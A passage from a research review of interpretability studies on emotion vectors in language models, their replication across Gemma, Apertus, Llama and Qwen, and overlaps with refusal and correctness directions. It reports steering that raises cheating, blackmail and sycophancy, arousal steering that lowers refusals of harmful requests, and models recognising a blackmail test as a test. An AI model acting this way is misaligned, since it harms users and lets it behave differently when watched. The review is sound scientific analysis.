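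They also made a second set of vectors from dialogues. On the 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, the two sets agreed fairly well, with an average R² of 0.66. Agreement was much lower for "calm" and "loving", which are central to the results on cheating, blackmail and sycophancy. Claude wrote the dialogues too, so even good agreement would not fully answer the objection. Repeating the steering with the "calm" vector from the dialogues would show whether the effect on cheating depends on the stories.

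The other main limitation is that these findings all come from one closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers outside Anthropic can't record or steer its activations, so they can test the findings only by repeating the method in open models.

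## Which parts of the emotion findings reappear in other models?

Sofroniew and colleagues expected their broad findings to hold in other models and the details to vary. Several researchers have since checked how emotion vectors are arranged in open models, which requires only stories and recorded activations. The effects on cheating, blackmail and sycophancy are harder to check because testing them requires steering, which few of the follow-up studies include.

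### The same recipe in Gemma 2 27B

The closest replication is *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), which applied the original study's method to Gemma 2 27B, a 46-layer base model from Google. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories using the original prompt, 171 emotions and 100 topics, then read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. The main analysis used layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model, the same relative depth as in the original study.

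| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation along the first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variation along the second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation of the first with valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second with arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The Claude study gives its first two shares as 27% and 14% in its charts but 26% and 15% in a caption. The match is close with either pair of figures.

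The correlations are based on the 45 emotions that have human ratings in both studies. When Hollowell resampled these emotions, the 95% range was 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Claude's figures fall inside both ranges, so there is no good evidence that the two models differ. But the ranges are wide enough that a sizeable difference is still possible.

Hollowell also sorted Gemma's emotion vectors into ten families, such as joy, anger and fear, and compared these families with Claude's. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, averaged 0.66 over 50 runs of the sorting algorithm. Pairs of runs on Gemma's vectors averaged 0.69, so Gemma's families match Claude's about as closely as they match each other from run to run.

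One result did not replicate in Gemma. Claude's vectors had responded to 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, but in Gemma the intended emotion did not score highest for any of them. Some vectors score high on almost any text, so Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the messages. The intended emotion then ranked in the top 15 of 171 for all 12 messages; by chance, this would happen for about one. Hollowell chose this correction after seeing the first result and does not count it as a replication. The test was also harder than the original because Hollowell took the scores at the end of the user's message instead of the start of a reply.

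Claude wrote the stories for both studies, so differences between the vectors can't come from different authors. But Gemma's vectors may therefore reflect Claude's clichés too, so the main objection to the original study remains unanswered.

### Why arousal did not count

Hollowell does not count the arousal axis as replicated in Gemma, although its correlation there is slightly higher than in Claude. Hollowell required an axis to be stable across layers and across different sets of emotions, and arousal met neither requirement. Its correlation with the second component was 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and became consistently positive only from layer 27. When Hollowell repeated the layer-31 analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43.

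The size of the emotion set may explain why Hollowell's results differ from those of Sun and colleagues (2026), who used 27 emotions in three chat models. They found that no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54, but a supervised fit, which uses the human ratings to choose a direction, reached 0.87. Hollowell's supervised fit on the full emotion set reached 0.89.

The instability comes partly from the method. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much of the variation they explain, without using the arousal ratings. In Gemma, the second and third components explain 13.4% and 11.6% of the variation. When two components are this close, a small change in the data can mix them or swap their order. At layer 26, the second component alone had an absolute correlation of 0.41 with arousal, while the best combination of the second and third reached 0.71, because the third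 component carried more of the arousal information than the second.

Claude's arousal axis might not meet this standard either. Sofroniew and colleagues describe arousal in Claude as a mixture of the second and third components that varies by layer. A stable arousal axis did not replicate in other models, but the original study had not established one in Claude.

### Emotion scores on ordinary text

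Hollowell also checked the vectors on text that Claude had not written. For every pair of emotions, Hollowell measured the correlation between their scores over 831,703 tokens from web text, conversations and other sources. These correlations closely matched the cosine similarities between the vectors (r = 0.907).

Much of this match follows from how the scores work. The correlation between two vectors' scores is the weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used to compare truth probes. If activations varied equally in every direction, this correlation would equal the ordinary cosine, whatever the text was about. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the match was not guaranteed. But random vectors with the same cosine similarities might also have produced a good match, and Hollowell did not test any.

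A second check identified which of about 25 million tokens each vector scored highest on. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), this was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". For 36 of them, it was the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which hides a person's name in one collection of conversations. Random directions scored highest on such uninformative tokens more often, in 66% of cases.

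The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion. But of the 148 top-scoring documents that contained the emotion's own word, only nine had their highest score on that word. A monitor built on these vectors could help find emotional passages, but its highest-scoring token would often be a poor guide to what mattered in the passage.

### Valence before any layer runs

Hollowell also averaged the fixed starting vectors that Gemma looks up for each token in a story, and made emotion vectors from these averages in the usual way. Because no layer has processed these starting vectors, the result can depend only on which words the stories contain and how often, not on their order or context.

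| | Starting vectors | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cosine similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With a correlation of 0.48, the first component accounts for 23% of the variation in valence ratings, compared with 52% at layer 31. So a valence axis does not require understanding the stories, because happy and unhappy stories use different words and the starting vectors already reflect those differences. Barenholtz found much the same with static word vectors.

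The layers do add something, since the correlation rises. But a valence axis is weak evidence that a model represents a character's emotion, and even weaker evidence that it represents an emotion of its own.

Hollowell concludes that the starting vectors lack arousal and the network has to compute it. The check is less convincing here because it tests only the second component, and Hollowell's results show that arousal is often on a different component in the early layers. The starting vectors could carry arousal on their first or third component and still score 0.18 on the second. A probe trained to predict the human arousal ratings from the starting vectors would be a fairer test.

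### Size and chat training

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) later extended the work to six Gemma 2 models, the base and chat versions at three sizes. Hollowell ran the same stories through all six. The table gives the correlations with human ratings, measured about two-thirds of the way through each model's layers.

| Size | Valence, base | Valence, chat | Arousal, base | Arousal, chat |
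|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 9B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 27B | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The valence correlation hardly changes with model size. But the component that correlates with valence accounts for less of the variation in larger models, falling from 31.6% in the 2B base model to 26.7% in the 27B one, although Hollowell had predicted a rise. Larger models spread the differences between emotions over more directions.

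Chat training raised the valence correlation and lowered the arousal correlation at every size, but no change reached 0.15, the smallest difference Hollowell had decided would count before collecting the data. That threshold is stricter than necessary because it assumes the correlations being compared come from different emotions, when both come from the same 45. Chat training could still have small effects.

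The arousal correlation also appears to strengthen with model size, but this depends on a rounding decision. Two-thirds of the 2B model's 26 layers is 17.33, which Hollowell rounded to 17. In the base version, the correlation was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. Using layer 18 removes almost all of the difference between the 2B and 27B base models.

The overall arrangement of the vectors was very similar in all six models. Hollowell compared the tables of cosine similarities between emotions for nine pairs of models, including the base and chat versions at each size. Agreement between the tables ranged from 0.992 to 0.996, where 1 means identical. High scores are easy to get on this measure, and even the starting vectors of the 27B base model scored 0.88 against those from its layer 31. Still, the result supports an assumption in the Claude study, which used one set of vectors to compare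 Claude's base and chat versions.

### Matching emotions by their words

Hollowell next tested whether the vectors in one Gemma model could be used to predict those in another. Hollowell fitted a rotation and a single change of scale on four-fifths of the emotions, then used them to map the remaining fifth from one model to the other. A prediction succeeded if the nearest of the second model's 171 vectors belonged to the same emotion. Across 15 pairs of models, one of 2,565 predictions failed.

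Two further results weaken this evidence that the models share a way of representing emotions. The same kind of map worked every time on the starting vectors, before any layer had run. Hollowell also took the two models' vectors from stories on different topics. The maps still did well, but a comparison of word counts, which used neither a model nor a map, also matched the right emotion 88% of the time, and did just as well with the emotion names removed. Stories about guilt share enough vocabulary across topics to be recognised by it.

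In a separate test, the AUROC of a valence axis fell from above 0.83 to about 0.52, close to chance, in a control with nonsense words. A high AUROC for valence is therefore not enough evidence without a check on the words that produce it.

The six models are also closely related. They share a tokenizer, and Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger one. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about other families.

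### Gemma 4 and Apertus

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed result in two models from different families. Gemma-4-E4B is a small chat model with 42 layers, and Apertus-8B is a chat model with 32 layers and public training data. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then read its own stories and the other model's.

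The highest valence correlations were 0.83 in Gemma 4 and 0.76 in Apertus, close to Claude's 0.81. These are the best results from about 40 layers in Gemma 4 and 30 in Apertus. Chance cannot explain them, because with some 170 emotions, the best of 40 unrelated layers would reach only about 0.17. But the models differ greatly in ways that these highest correlations don't show.

| Model and layer | Apertus's stories | Gemma's stories |
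|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, layer 16 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4, layer 17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 4, layer 28 (two-thirds) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Apertus, layer 11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Apertus, layer 21 (two-thirds) | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Apertus, layer 31 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Van der Ben and colleagues would have found a valence axis in Apertus but none in Gemma 4 if they had read only the layer two-thirds of the way through each model, as the Claude study did. Gemma 4 also differs from Gemma 2 27B, where valence stays strong in the later layers, so a model's family does not predict where a valence axis will appear.

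The correlation between the first component and valence drops suddenly after layer 16, but Gemma 4 may still represent valence in later layers. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed gradually, and no two layers scored below 0.73 on centred kernel alignment. The first component is the direction that varies most, so another feature could have overtaken valence. Suppose valence has a variance of 10 at one layer and another feature has 9. If the next layer raises the other feature to 11, that feature becomes the first component, and the correlation with valence falls sharply even though the valence information is unchanged. A probe trained on the valence ratings at each layer would show whether this happened.

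The correlation for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. With Apertus's stories, it never exceeded 0.21 in either model. With Gemma's, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma 4. Since both models did better with Gemma's stories, the difference cannot come from each model doing best on its own writing. Gemma's stories may contain clearer signs of agitation and calm, but van der Ben and colleagues did not test this.

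### Agreement between models, disagreement between methods

Jeong compared more families, using 21 emotions in the base and chat versions of six small models. Jeong gave each model the same short passages describing people's emotions and took the activation at the last token, from the layer where that model's emotion vectors were furthest apart.

The distance patterns in five of the six chat models (Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Mistral and two generations of Llama) correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.92, and the two Llamas correlated most strongly. For each of these five, the base and chat versions correlated at 0.92 or more.

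Gemma-3 1B was the exception. Its base version, which was extremely anisotropic, matched no other model well. Its chat version was slightly less anisotropic and correlated with the five other chat models at 0.53 to 0.63. Low numerical precision may be part of the problem, because the base model's calculations broke down from about layer 12. Jeong used layer 9, before the breakdown, but suggests repeating the measurement at higher precision.

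Similar emotion distances did not mean similar behaviour. The distances in the Qwen model and the smaller Llama correlated at 0.81, but when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen abandoned its correct answer in 80% of tests and Llama in 20%.

Jeong then kept the model the same and changed the method. The chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote stories about each emotion instead of reading passages, and Jeong recorded activations from those stories. The table gives the correlation between the distance patterns before and after each change.

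| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings for the written stories | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers in the model | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The eight settings included the number of prompts and samples, the length of the stories, the layer and token position, and the baseline subtracted from each emotion. Changing all eight at once left almost no agreement between results from the same model, even though different models had agreed well when measured with one method.

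Both results can hold because the pattern of distances between emotions also depends on the texts used to measure it. Incidental similarities, such as the guilt and sadness passages both being set in hospitals, raise the agreement between models given the same passages. A different set of texts has different incidental similarities, so the agreement disappears even if the model represents guilt and sadness exactly as before.

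Noise can also produce a correlation near zero. One version of the settings used a single story per emotion. The other used five prompts with ten stories each, but always chose the most likely next token, so the ten stories for each prompt should be identical. The comparison may therefore be between about one distinct story and five. If each pattern correlated at 0.3 with a well-measured one, and their errors were unrelated, they would correlate with each other at only about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

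The figures of 0.02 and 0.03 show that two studies can both report extracting "emotion vectors from generated stories" and measure almost unrelated things. They do not show that any one setting has a very large effect, because Jeong did not change the eight settings separately and tested only two models. The high agreement between families also needs qualification, because Jeong did not compare it with the agreement that word counts alone would give.

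Hollowell's work suggests that larger samples help. The Gemma 2 studies used 1,200 stories per emotion on matched topics, and resampling those stories left the similarities within a model almost unchanged. A larger sample removes much of the noise, but the stories still reflect the habits of the one author who wrote them all.

### Steering outside Claude

Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues steered a model, so their results describe where emotion vectors lie but don't show whether the vectors affect what these models write.

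Some evidence suggests that steering can change the emotional tone of the text other models produce. Jeong steered eight of the twelve models at five strengths. The chat version of Gemma-3 1B produced coherent emotional text at low strengths, such as a description of a "quiet feeling". The base version produced no text or repeated a single word, such as "contemplation".

The effect on preferences has been tested in a second model, but only within Claude's family. Hollowell points out that an appendix to the Claude study reports that steering the base model also shifted its preferences. The effect therefore does not require chat training, but the result does not show whether it occurs in other families.

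The sycophancy finding partly reappears in Llama and Qwen. According to van der Ben and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found that steering along valence and arousal changed both sycophancy and refusal. Valence and arousal are broad axes, so the experiment does not test whether a vector for one emotion, such as "loving", has the same effect in Llama as in Claude.

None of these studies repeats the experiments on cheating or blackmail. The blackmail test may be hard to repeat if other models also recognise it as a test. The coding tasks should be easier to repeat, because they need only an open model that can write code and sometimes cheats. Researchers could also use an open model to compare the emotion directions with many random directions of the same length.

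Moving an emotion vector from one model to another is a separate problem. Xing and colleagues found a match between mapped emotion vectors in vision-language models, but this does not guarantee that the vectors have the same effect on behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker did steer one model with sentiment directions mapped from another. Sentiment is close to valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), so a broad valence direction might transfer too. Finer distinctions, such as between "desperate" and "afraid", could transfer less reliably.

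As with refusal, researchers would need to fit the map between models on neutral text, so that it cannot learn where emotions are represented in the receiving model. Only Anthropic can record the activations needed to move Claude's vectors to another model. But Hollowell has published the vectors for Gemma 2 27B, so other researchers can already test whether those vectors steer that model.

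## Are these signals separate from one another?

Researchers have mostly studied correctness, refusal, self-description and emotion one at a time. The signals could still overlap, and steering along one could change behaviour tied to another. Researchers usually check for this by measuring the cosine similarity between two directions, but a value near zero is weaker evidence of independence than they tend to assume.

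### What a small cosine shows

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Hidden states in Llama 3.1 70B have 8,192 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.011.

*When Models Examine Themselves* reports a cosine of 0.063 in this model between the refusal direction and the self-description direction, which Dadfar found by comparing the word "glint" in two settings. The overlap is small, since moving an activation 10 units along one direction moves it only 0.63 units along the other. But two random directions would almost never have a cosine this large, because it is 5.7 standard deviations from zero. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the cosine had the opposite sign (−0.026) and was only 1.7 standard deviations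 from zero.

Random vectors are too simple a comparison, however, because they are equally likely to point in any direction, while directions computed from real activations tend to lie where the activations vary most. Ying and colleagues found that most of the variation in Llama 3.3 70B's activations, which have the same number of dimensions, lies in fewer than 100 of them. Cosines between random directions confined to 100 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cosine of 0.063 would be unremarkable. A shared confound could also produce a cosine of this size. If both directions had a component of 0.25 along some feature of format, that alone would contribute 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06.

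*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed that a few dimensions can dominate the cosine between any two of a model's activations. One remedy is whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), whitening reduced the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors to 0.001–0.040 in all seven embedding models tested. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a similar correction to judge whether two concepts are separable. However, whitening also magnifies the dimensions that hardly vary, where estimates of a direction are noisiest.

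Two signals can be dependent even if their directions are exactly perpendicular. Two directions can give almost the same scores if they differ only where the activations hardly vary, as with the truth probes that Ying and colleagues compared. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that, for points spread evenly over a sphere, scores along two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated but still dependent, because a point with a very high score on one must score near zero on the other.

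Later layers can also link two perpendicular directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal. Dadfar nevertheless treats the angle as a sign that whatever holds back introspective language works independently of refusal. In the only behavioural check, Llama refused all three harmful prompts while steered towards self-description, but it would still have done so 6% of the time if steering had cut its refusal rate to 40%. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the model reported injected concepts more often, which suggests that refusal is connected to at least one kind of self-report.

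### Refusing for lack of knowledge and for safety

Kazei's ConfabQA experiments left open whether a model that declines a question it can't answer uses the same signal as one that declines a harmful request. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two using 213 matched sets of four prompts. In one set, the user asks how to find a phone number for:

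- a character in a novel that does not exist (a knowledge refusal)
- a named person who lives in the user's building (a safety refusal)
- the Library of Congress (the control for the first)
- the building's management office (the control for the second)

Son and colleagues tested chat models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, plus a version of each that they trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the sets of four prompts in which all six models refused the first two and answered the other two. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activation on the controls from the average on the refused prompts.

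The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, usually between a quarter and halfway through the model. In two newer models, the similarity was 0.78 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 0.72 (Gemma 3 12B). A separate set of 125 matched examples gave 0.76 in Qwen3.5-9B.

Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction halfway between the two. This is the same result in another form. For two unit vectors with cosine c, the projection of either onto the halfway direction is always

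√((1 + c) / 2)

so a cosine of 0.70 gives 0.92 and one of 0.79 gives 0.95. Two directions at right angles would still score 0.71. A more cautious measure is c², the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is 49–63%.

The control for shared templates is weaker than Son and colleagues suggest. They reason that if similar wording explained why the two kinds of refused prompt have similar activations, the control prompts, which use the same wording, should have activations at least as similar to each other. The controls were more similar at every layer (0.938 against 0.898 in Llama, for example), as the template explanation predicts, so the result can't rule that explanation out.

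Subtracting a matched control protects better, because it removes the wording that a refused prompt and its control share. But it leaves in whatever the edit changes, and the edits to safety prompts resemble the edits to knowledge prompts. Son and colleagues told the model that wrote both kinds of control to prefer public institutions and official contacts, and in the example both edits replace a named individual with an organisation. Part of the shared direction could therefore represent that change rather than refusal. A classifier trained on the words of the safety prompts and tested on the knowledge prompts would show how much.

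Probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, about as well as they classified safety refusals. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were 95–96% accurate on knowledge refusals but only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. A simpler possibility is that the knowledge probes learnt to detect invented names, which separated real from nonexistent things in Galeone and colleagues' experiment but don't help identify safety refusals. Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold, so AUROC would be a fairer test of transfer.

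To test behaviour, Son and colleagues added each direction while their three further-trained models read the harmless control prompts. Both directions made the models refuse more of both kinds of control prompt. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. Steering with only the part specific to one kind of refusal shifted the reason given towards missing information or safety, but they support this with a pair of example prompts rather than a count.

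The experiment shows that either direction can cause refusals. Showing that both kinds of refusal depend on a shared direction would also require evidence that removing it weakens both. When Joad and colleagues removed the general safety direction, many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests remained, which suggests that the dependence is only partial.

### Correct reasoning and refusal

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, looked for a conflict between reasoning well and refusing harmful requests. They trained Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 examples of worked reasoning with no harmful content. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20% of harmful requests, up from 10%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25%, up from 13%.

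In both original models, the direction from wrong to correct solutions pointed slightly away from the refusal direction. After whitening, the cosine between them was negative from the middle layers onwards, with an average magnitude of about 0.13. Zhu and colleagues infer that improving a model's reasoning makes it less likely to refuse.

The correctness direction has a serious confound. The correct solutions were reference answers from the datasets, while the models wrote the wrong ones, so the direction could separate two styles of writing. The activations also moved as predicted only in the larger model. In the layers that Zhu and colleagues judged most relevant, training shifted the 7B model away from refusal in every layer, but the 3B model's shifts went in both directions and almost cancelled out.

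Any conflict between safety and reasoning can also be avoided. When Zhu and colleagues penalised movement along the refusal direction during training, the models stayed safe and kept their reasoning scores. Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did not show the pattern of safety declining while reasoning was preserved, so there is no sign yet of a general trade-off.

### Steering refusal and sycophancy with emotion

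Emotion and refusal are the clearest case of two nearly perpendicular signals that affect each other. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 27 emotions from labelled online comments, then fitted two perpendicular axes to the models' own ratings of each emotion's valence and arousal.

Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 English words onto the valence and arousal axes in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on the valence axis correlated with human ratings at 0.71, so the label fits well. The correlation for arousal was only 0.23, although steering along that axis did make Llama's writing calmer or more agitated.

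Raising arousal made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and lowering it made them refuse more. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused and the share of output that broke down when arousal was raised.

| Model and strength | Arousal lowered | No steering | Arousal raised | Broken output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.10 | 90.0 | 86.5 | 82.5 | under 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.45 | about 94 | 86.5 | about 5 | 29–71% |
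| Qwen3-8B, 3.0 | 97.0 | 89.5 | 67.0 | 17% |
| Qwen3-14B, 3.0 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 67.0 | 0.5% |

The fall to 5% in Llama is hard to interpret because broken text doesn't count as a refusal. The range of 29–71% covers arousal steering in both directions. Qwen3-14B gives the most convincing result, a drop of 22.5 points with almost no broken output, though it required steering nearly seven times as strong as the strongest used in Llama. Steering along valence also changed refusal in Llama, but less consistently.

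Nine random directions had almost no effect on refusal in Llama. Three of them lay in the plane of the valence and arousal axes, which is puzzling because any direction in that plane is a mixture of the two, so most such directions should have had some effect.

Sun and colleagues measured an angle of 86.5 degrees between Llama's refusal direction and this plane, almost the same as the 86.4 degrees between refusal and self-description that Dadfar took as a sign of independence. The refusal direction's component along arousal is −0.021, so a push of 0.30 towards higher arousal moves the activation only about 0.006 against refusal. Yet that push lowered the refusal rate from 86.5% to 59.5%, so most of the effect must come from something other than this small shift along the refusal direction.

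The sycophancy results come only from Llama. Sun and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion, and counted how often it chose the user's answer.

| Questions | Arousal −0.30 | No steering | Arousal +0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 61% | 78% | 84% |
| Language research | 84% | 97% | – |
| Philosophy | 65% | 69% | 71% (at +0.25) |

Lowering valence reduced agreement on the political questions further, to 47%. On the language-research questions, both raising and lowering valence reduced agreement, as expected if steering simply disturbs a model that agrees 97% of the time.

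The findings fit poorly with the results for single emotions. Adding the vector for anger, disgust, excitement, fear, joy or sadness raised refusal in every case, to 92.5–98.5% at a strength of 0.30. Excitement is high in arousal, so it should have lowered refusal. This may be because Sun and colleagues computed each emotion vector as a difference from neutral text, so all six would share whatever separates emotional from neutral writing. The method removes this shared component before fitting the two axes. The sycophancy results also differ from those in Claude, where steering towards "calm", a low-arousal emotion, increased agreement with users' delusions.

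### Do changed word probabilities explain it?

Sun and colleagues propose that emotion steering works by changing how likely individual words are. About 83% of Llama's refusals begin with "I", compared with 5% of its other replies, which often begin with words such as "Here". If the words typical of refusals lie in the unpleasant, low-arousal part of the plane, raising arousal would make them less likely, so the model would refuse less.

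The probabilities change as this account predicts. With arousal raised by 0.30, a refusal word was the most likely opening for 68% of harmful requests, down from 91%. But anything that stops a model from refusing will also make the opening words of a refusal less likely, so this doesn't show which change comes first.

In a stronger test, Sun and colleagues froze the scores of 21 typical words at their initial values for the rest of the reply. Without steering, this cut refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words changed nothing. With arousal lowered by 0.10, freezing the typical words cut refusals from 90.0% to 44.0%. Lowering arousal therefore raised refusals by 3.5 points when the words were free to change and by 18 points when they were frozen. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that steering works through these words and that freezing them makes its effect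 collapse. Some of the effect may survive because steering had already altered the initial scores before they were frozen.

The random words are also a poor control. A word such as "I" has a very high score at the start of a refusal, and freezing the score at that level would disrupt the rest of the sentence. Most random words have low scores throughout, so freezing them has little effect. Freezing 21 equally common words that have no link to refusal would be a fairer comparison.

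On average, refusal words and compliance words differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal. A direct effect on words should therefore make valence the better control, but arousal gave more consistent results. Sun and colleagues do not claim that word probabilities are the only mechanism, and their evidence does not rule out a large effect elsewhere in the model.

### Which pairs overlap

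The four signals make six pairs, and only the three that include refusal have direct measurements.

| Pair | Cosine | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and emotion | 0.06 with the valence–arousal plane (Llama) | Arousal steering changes refusal in Llama and Qwen3 |
| Refusal and self-description | 0.063 and −0.026 (Llama) | Three prompts tested, no change |
| Refusal and correctness | About 0.13 in size, mostly negative (Qwen2.5) | Reasoning training weakened refusal in two of five models |
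| Correctness and emotion | – | – |
| Correctness and self-description | – | – |
| Emotion and self-description | – | – |

The largest overlap is between two kinds of refusal, declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety. Among the pairs in the table, emotion and refusal have the best evidence of a causal link, even though their cosine similarity is close to zero.

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison for the last three pairs. Kaiser and Enderby applied truth probes to models' statements about themselves, but did not test whether the truth and self-description directions overlap. The missing comparison between emotion and self-description matters most for interpreting emotion vectors, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion directions were used for both the assistant and generic characters.

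One experiment could cover all six pairs of signals by finding the four directions at the same layers of one open chat model, steering along each in turn, and measuring all four behaviours each time, with random directions for comparison.
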